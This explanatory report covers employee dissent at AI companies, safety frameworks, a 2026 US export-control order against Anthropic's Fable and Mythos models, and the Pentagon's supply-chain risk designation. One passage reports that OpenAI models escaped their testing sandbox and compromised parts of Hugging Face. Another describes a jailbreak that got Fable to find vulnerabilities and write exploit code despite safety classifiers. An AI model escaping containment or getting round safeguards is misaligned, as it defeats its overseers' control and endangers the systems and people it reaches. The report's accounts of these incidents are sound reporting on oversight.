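# Employee dissent at AI companies over government directions and safety decisions

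## What are the disputes about, and what forms does dissent take?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the US, build AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can make. Before they sell access to a new model, they have to decide whether it is safe enough. In 2026 the US government intervened in such decisions at Anthropic, ordering the company to hold models back and pressing it to allow military uses it had ruled out.

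Employees dissent when they express or act on disagreement with a decision by their company or government, in ways that range from talking to a manager to resigning. Their dissent matters to outsiders partly because employees see things that outsiders cannot. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than any they have released.

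### What a company decides before a release

A release decision is a company's choice whether, when and to whom to make a model available. It follows a series of smaller decisions, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides into three stages. During research, staff keep the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. During internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model, test whether it behaves as they intend and monitor it closely. External deployment adds protection against misuse by customers. A dispute can begin at any stage. Withholding the model from the public does not settle it, because, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

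The rules for these choices are in a company's safety framework, a published document setting out which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training, internal use or release. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The basic mechanism is an if-then rule in which the company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and promises matching safeguards if the model has it.

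The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. Models that reach High require safeguards before deployment, and those that reach Critical also require them during development.

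Astra was the first model to which OpenAI applied its upper threshold, Critical. In August 2026 the company slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without someone guiding each step.

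At OpenAI, several people and groups review test results before a release. The head of preparedness leads threat modelling, testing and the setting of thresholds, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), which cited the company's job advertisement. A Safety Advisory Group then reviews the evidence. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and the board can reverse that decision.

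The advisory group has limited power. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it, and OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". So when a safety researcher argues against a release and loses, the person who made the decision usually had the authority to make it. The researcher can still think the decision was terrible, but it is much harder to call it a violation of the rules.

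Under the second version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made decisions together. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to be independent of management, can request outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

The frameworks keep changing, which is itself a source of disputes. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and called it a "voluntary framework" in the announcement (Anthropic, 2026). In April it added in the policy's change log that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, even where the policy does not require it (Anthropic, 2026). Employees who want a pause will now more often have to convince the company that one is warranted,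 rather than point to its 2023 commitment.

OpenAI has been revising its rules too. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was under way. The breach happened in July, when OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Who applies the rules is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

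Reasonable employees could disagree about how to apply one clause in the 2025 text. It allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Nearly all of these conditions require judgement, and the people making it have a product waiting to be released.

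Some safety commitments are no longer entirely voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, accompanies the Preparedness Framework and is meant to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. An employee who can show a breach of the framework may therefore have a legal complaint as well as an ethical one.

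### Four kinds of government direction

A government direction is any attempt by a state to decide what an AI company does with a model. Directions carry different consequences for a company that refuses.

A **binding order** carries a legal penalty for disobedience. The clearest example is the is-informed letter that Anthropic received on June 12, 2026. The US Commerce Department uses such letters to tell one company privately that a named export now needs a licence. This one covered the models Fable and Mythos, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), so an engineer who shared access with a foreign colleague could have been taking part in a violation.

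Refusing a **request** carries no legal penalty, though it may have other consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic submit their models to a voluntary federal review, and in August 2026 Axios noted that nobody had published the details.

With a **contract term**, the government is a customer and specifies in the purchase contract what it may do with the model. The company can decline to sign, but it then loses the business.

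A **threat** is a warning that the company will be harmed if it does not give in. In the Pentagon dispute, the threatened harm was a supply-chain risk designation, a government finding that restricts the use of a supplier's products in government work.

What an employee's objection asks of the company depends on whether the government has issued a binding order, made a request, proposed a contract term or made a threat. Objecting to a binding order means asking the company to break the law or fight the order in court, and an employee who ignores the order may face personal legal risk. Objecting to a request means asking management to make a different business decision, which is an ordinary thing for staff to want. Contract terms leave the most room for objection before the company signs, and much less afterward. Threats are awkward because an executive can honestly say both that the company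 had a choice and that it had none.

In practice, the categories overlap. On June 26 the Commerce Department cleared Mythos for a list of approved organisations. In its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government" on protocols, standards and releases. That commitment appears voluntary, but Anthropic made it while a binding order still kept its best models off the market.

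Staff may also be unable to check which kind of direction they are dealing with. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not disclosed the June 12 order. Employees without access to the order had to rely on management's account of what it required.

### Who is more cautious, and who gives way

Two questions sort most of these disputes. Is the government more cautious than the company, or less? And does the company comply or resist?

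| | The company complies | The company resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Government more cautious** | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Anthropic allegedly refuses to fix a security flaw before the June order (Anthropic disputes this) |
| **Government less cautious** | A supplier drops a limit on use to keep a government customer (a type of case, not a particular one) | Anthropic refuses the US military certain uses in early 2026 |

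The June withdrawal belongs in the top left cell, though Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the reasons for the order while announcing compliance. A dissenter at the company might have wanted a court challenge, or might have thought the government was right and the public protest a mistake. A foreign employee who lost access to the models under the order had a more personal grievance.

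The top right cell depends on a disputed claim. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' summary of the parties' positions, the White House presents the order as a response to Anthropic's refusal to fix a critical vulnerability, which Anthropic disputes. If the White House account is accurate, an employee who thought the flaw was serious would have agreed with the government against their employer. Otherwise, this episode provides no example for the cell.

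In the bottom right cell, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government blacklisted the company in response, according to the news report *Anthropic disables Claude Fable 5 models over US export control order*. Some employees of a company in that position will want it to hold firm or refuse more uses. Others may believe that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its armed forces use a tool.

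The cases in the bottom left cell, where a company gives up a limit to please a government customer, are the hardest for outsiders to detect because neither party gains much by announcing the change. The staff who maintain the limit are the most likely to notice, and their dissent may be the only way anyone else finds out.

How cautious an employee is does not determine their position in this grid. Someone who wants stricter safeguards would side with the government in the top row and against it in the bottom row, while someone who distrusts state power over private companies would side against it in both. A rule such as "staff should support the company when it resists" will therefore please different people depending on the row, so it is worth testing any such rule on both.

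### Disputes with no government in them

Many of the sharpest disagreements stay inside the companies. In November 2026, Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believed that the newest internal models could be safely released. One proposal was to restrict frontier models to internal use, and another was to stop training new ones. Employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

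Two dozen sources are enough to show that the argument is happening, but not how widely staff share the view, because worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. The companies said they were already acting. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic pointed to delays in training a recent model to allow for more security work.

Employees can also object that their company is too cautious. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad, and an employee who sees customers turned away for asking harmless questions may agree with those users.

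### The forms of dissent

An employee who disagrees has roughly seven options. They appear here in order of severity, meaning how far each one goes against the employer's wishes and how hard it is to reverse.

1. **Private objection.** The employee tells a manager or colleagues. Often nobody writes it down.
2. **Formal complaint.** The employee uses an internal channel, a company procedure for raising concerns, such as a hotline or a named officer. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation of the Preparedness Framework, and the company undertakes to track and investigate it. Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in February 2026 and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.
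3. **Refusal of a task.** The employee stays in the job but will not do a particular piece of work, such as removing a safeguard.
4. **Collective letter.** Staff sign a joint statement, inside the company or in public. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).
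5. **Disclosure to an authority.** The employee takes the matter to a regulator, a legislator or another body with power to act.
6. **Disclosure to the press.** The employee talks to a journalist, usually without being named, as Mills's sources did.
7. **Resignation.** The employee leaves, with or without saying why.

Whistleblowing can take several of the forms listed here. It means disclosing suspected danger or wrongdoing to someone with the power to act on it, inside or outside the organisation, so a formal complaint and a report to a regulator can both qualify. The risk of retaliation, meaning punishment for dissent, tends to grow further down the list.

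The order is only approximate. A quiet resignation may harm the company less than a leak but harm the employee far more. A departure is also not always dissent. Axios listed four senior safety and ethics staff who had recently left OpenAI, but it did not give their reasons.

The economist Albert Hirschman offered a simpler way to sort these acts in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When an organisation that people belong to or buy from gets worse, they can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people put off leaving and gives voice time to work.

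Resignation is a form of exit. Private objections, complaints, letters and disclosures to an authority or the press are forms of voice, though disclosures bypass management. Refusing a task falls between exit and voice, because the employee withdraws from one piece of work but stays to argue about the rest.

The scheme is useful because Hirschman explains how exit and voice affect each other. Voice carries more weight when the speaker could credibly leave. AI researchers are unusually able to do so, since companies have offered some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the International Business Times report. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, made a similar point about OpenAI's decision to slow down in August 2026. He argued to Axios that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

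But exit also weakens voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation then has fewer critics. Hirschman added that when an organisation's output affects everyone, leaving doesn't end a person's stake in its decisions. A researcher who resigns over a dangerous model, for example, can still be affected by its release. He thought the real choice for such people was between voice from within and voice from outside.

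An encyclopedia article that shares the title of Hirschman's book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, objects that he treats loyalty mainly as something that limits exit and voice, when it can be a response in itself. An employee may trust the leadership, accept the decision and carry on in good faith. The article adds that people may also do nothing. From the outside, an employee who stays quiet out of trust looks the same as one who stays quiet out of fear or because complaining seems pointless, and none of them appears in a count of letters, leaks or resignations.

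## What happened when the US government told companies to hold back models?

In June 2026 the US government got two AI companies to hold back new models. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because officials had asked it to.

### The executive order of June 2

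Shortly before this, President Trump had signed an executive order that made government review of new models voluntary. He had nearly signed an almost identical draft, which the White House abruptly postponed in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). That draft would have given officials up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and Trump settled on 30.

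The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models could then choose to give the government early access and work with officials to pick the first outside users. The agencies had 60 days to set this up, so the process was not due until August.

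Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of new models. This limits only how officials can read that section, and a later clause preserves the powers Congress has already given to government departments, including export control.

### From launch to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to a vetted group of organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor Fable's conversations and block requests that look like harmful hacking. Anthropic set them to block many innocent requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would probably still not reach anything dangerous.

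Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. The report says the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, but he also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

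Accounts of the following day, June 12, conflict. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites an administration official who said that officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Another source told Herrera and Nolan that the government had not previously indicated that it saw Fable as such a threat.

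Both sides may be partly right. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., more than four hours after the 1 p.m. call. That left time for argument, but the timing does not fit with talks that began early in the day. Anthropic could also have learned of the jailbreak from Amazon without knowing how seriously the government took it.

The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic refused to do. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said the administration asked the company to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic refused to do either. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that senior officials called the controls a last resort. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.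 If so, Anthropic refused a request and obeyed a binding order on the same day. The two sides still dispute whether it also refused to fix the flaw.

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick when anyone in government had first raised the problem with Anthropic. They asked whether the company had seen the evidence and had a chance to respond to it.

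By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

### How the letter worked

An is-informed letter lets the Commerce Department control exports of a new technology without the slower process of writing a public rule and inviting comments on it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, first concludes that there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching a forbidden use, in this case military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The department then sends the company a letter naming the item and the transactions it wants to control.

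From that moment, the company needs a licence for each of those transactions until Commerce changes or withdraws the requirement. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve the letter itself. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the Anthropic letter before it was sent and that the law did not require such a review, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

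Commerce had used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. The letter covered exports to "any destination worldwide" and to any "foreign person", and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

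The rule on deemed exports locked out Anthropic's own staff. The law treats an export to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If a French engineer on a work visa opened Fable at a desk in San Francisco, then on Commerce's reading Anthropic would have exported the model to France. Lutnick's letter explicitly mentioned deemed exports and made no exception for employees. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

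Lawyers doubted that Commerce's reading was correct. Ordinary users send text to a server and get text back, but never receive the model itself. Cloud software works the same way, and BIS has traditionally treated it as outside its rules. Mayer Brown counted three official opinions to that effect, issued between 2009 and 2014. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

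The government could argue that a foreign rival could copy a model's abilities by training its own system on a huge number of the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument but notes that BIS does not count merely potential access to a technology as a release. Rozenshtein suggested another argument, that individual answers that help someone build a cyberweapon could themselves be controlled technology. He thought the legal basis at least plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground".

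The government's theory is strongest for Anthropic employees who handle the weights, the numbers that make up a model. They have access to the technology itself, which is probably a release even according to the Harvard essay. The theory is much weaker for customers, who made up nearly everyone the order cut off. One of those customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down.

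### Was the jailbreak serious enough?

In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable. Officials already had reasons to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, reported that Anthropic got government approval for a list of 111 organisations that would have access to Mythos, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable launched, so the jailbreak may have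 triggered the order without being the only reason for it.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws. In its later tests, three less capable models, including one from OpenAI, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a very large business to protect, but the result is specific enough for others to check. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

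I would not treat the tests as settling the matter, though.

They show that what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable was ordinary, but they don't rule out that someone could have pushed the same technique further, which is closer to what officials feared. However, officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many security experts think no company can build those today. Anthropic argued that applying that standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

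Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Jassy but on the government's evaluation of the risk. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's AI testing office. According to Anthropic, researchers from that office tested Fable's safeguards before and after the later repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if the office changed its view or was worried about something else, but neither side has published the evaluation.

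Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The security researcher Peter Girnus posted, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block models, which Amodei had called for in an essay published days earlier, with protections against political favouritism. It argued that this power should rest on a statute with a fair and transparent process, and that a private letter without detailed evidence did not meet that standard. It therefore obeyed the order, published its disagreement the same night and started negotiating, whereas in its earlier dispute with the Pentagon it had gone to court.

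### What employees made of it

Some Anthropic employees were convinced that the administration was trying to harm their company, according to a New York Times report described in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump's Model Meddling is Targeted*. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, defended Anthropic. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some people there joked that their company had "snitched", while others were sorry they had never got to use Fable.

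The Anthropic employees had some grounds for their suspicion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But the dispute over the Mythos access list gave officials a separate motive, and they soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model too. Hostility towards Anthropic may have made officials less patient without being the reason they acted.

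Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who did not work at Anthropic, speculated on X that safety-minded staff there might welcome anything that slowed AI development.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington within days. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by June 16, with the controls still in place. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) described scores of meetings involving Commerce, the Treasury, the NSA, the national cyber director and the White House science office. Personality clashes had made things worse. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cited people who said the friction fell because Amodei left much of the negotiating to others, including his co-founder Tom Brown.

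On June 26 Lutnick removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could legally use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had more safeguards. Axios reported that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the terms, and to change the list of organisations "at any time".

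He withdrew all the controls on June 30 in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access to Fable on July 1. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the fix for a flaw that Anthropic still considers minor inconveniences customers.

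In return, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to look for security problems and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It said it would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and show them its reports on misuse before publishing them. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard.

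Anthropic said that some of this continued work it was already doing. But the June 2 order had left early access up to each developer, and Anthropic promised it while Commerce was deciding whether to let its best products back on the market.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI received no such letter, but the administration asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 after the company showed the government what the model could do. OpenAI could legally have refused. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos, OpenAI announced that it would release a preview only to selected partners whom the government had approved.

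OpenAI described the limit as a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the following weeks and said that government reviews of this kind were not sustainable, Axios reported. Like Anthropic, it complied and objected, though its objection was milder and no one had yet publicly threatened it with penalties.

An OpenAI employee who wanted management to refuse would have struggled to persuade them that month, because Anthropic had apparently refused a request to withdraw a model and had then lost the use of its two best products for more than two weeks.

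At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June 2 order. That process is still formally voluntary, but after Kessler's answer, a company that receives a request has to consider that refusing may lead to an is-informed letter.

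## What happened when the US government told a company to loosen its limits?

In February 2026, the US government punished Anthropic for being too restrictive, less than four months before ordering it to withdraw Fable and Mythos. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's main model, for anything the law allowed. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether that was legal.

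### What the Pentagon asked for

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. This history, most of which is undisputed, comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But its usage policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

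Those two limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

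Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Pentagon), gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to follow the law would therefore not rule out the surveillance that worried him.

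His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, was mostly practical. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

Hegseth seems to have objected more to a supplier setting the two limits than to the limits themselves. When he met Anthropic's representatives on February 24, he called their concerns "understandable", but said that the department had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said that Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic could reasonably see that as flexibility, but to a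 military commander it meant phoning a software company during an operation.

### A deadline and two threats

At the end of the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

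Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other by treating Anthropic as a security risk and Claude as essential to security. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

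The formal notice reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and told him, "I think we are very close here."

### What the Defense Production Act could have forced

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to put contracts needed for national defence ahead of its other work. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company that receives such an order must normally accept it. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000 or both. A valid order would therefore have been binding, unlike the contract term.

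The government never used the Act, so it is unclear whether the Act could have removed the two limits. The rules generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not make what the buyer wants. Anthropic could have argued that the limits were among its regular terms. The government could have replied that Anthropic already wrote special terms for the Pentagon, and that deleting two restrictions from a contract does not create a new product.

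That reply works only if the limits exist solely in the contract. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted Anthropic also builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Removing such restrictions could require engineers to train Claude further.

The Act's priority power explicitly excludes contracts of employment, so the government could not have used it to conscript those engineers, and they could have resigned. Anthropic would still have owed the government the work, and its executives would have had to find someone else to do it.

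### What a supply-chain risk designation does

A designation restricts a company's customers, and doesn't require the company or its staff to do anything.

The Pentagon issued two designations on the same day under different laws. According to the law firm Jones Walker, that is why the dispute went to two courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope of the law** | The Pentagon's national security systems | Purchasing across the federal government |
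| **Court** | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| **Latest ruling** | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by 2–1 |

Congress wrote section 3252 because it feared that adversaries would sabotage military computer systems through their suppliers. Before excluding a supplier, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work, and explain the decision to Congress. Amodei wrote that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

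Hegseth's announcement went much further than the law. Government lawyers later conceded in court that military contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Under the section 3252 designation, contractors could even use Claude as a general tool to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

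By then, the announcement had alarmed customers. More than a hundred businesses told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for a project with the Food and Drug Administration. In an estimate made for a lawsuit, Anthropic said the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government did not rebut the estimate.

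### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors on March 26. In Washington, the appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war.

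In August, Lin's final ruling was almost entirely in Anthropic's favor. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused section 3252. Much of her evidence came from the government's own files. In the four-page memo that justified the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic "began engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute had become public. She also thought that Michael's "very close" email made little sense if he believed Anthropic was a saboteur.

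The government's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, government lawyers instead stressed that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it, and that nobody had explained why those tests would miss the tampering.

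Four weeks later, the appeals court majority accepted a version of the argument that Lin had rejected. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He was also concerned that overly restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

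The two courts differed partly because they reviewed different government actions. Lin also had to judge Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which are hard to explain as ordinary purchasing decisions. The appeals court reviewed only the narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, and Anthropic's refusal alone is a more plausible explanation for that.

The rulings do conflict on motive, however. Lin's evidence seems stronger to the extent that the Pentagon had a simpler option. Anthropic's lawyer argued at the appeal hearing in May that the government could have just stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

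The best argument on the Pentagon's side is that cancelling a contract alone would not have kept Claude out of military systems, because contractors build it into their own products. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and his brief is the only outside one that the appeals court's docket lists as supporting the Pentagon. Those who filed briefs for Anthropic included former judges, retired officers, civil liberties groups and industry associations.

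The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' military work. On September 3, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The designation in the Washington case was in force throughout, so his statement was accurate, though it looked like defiance of Lin.

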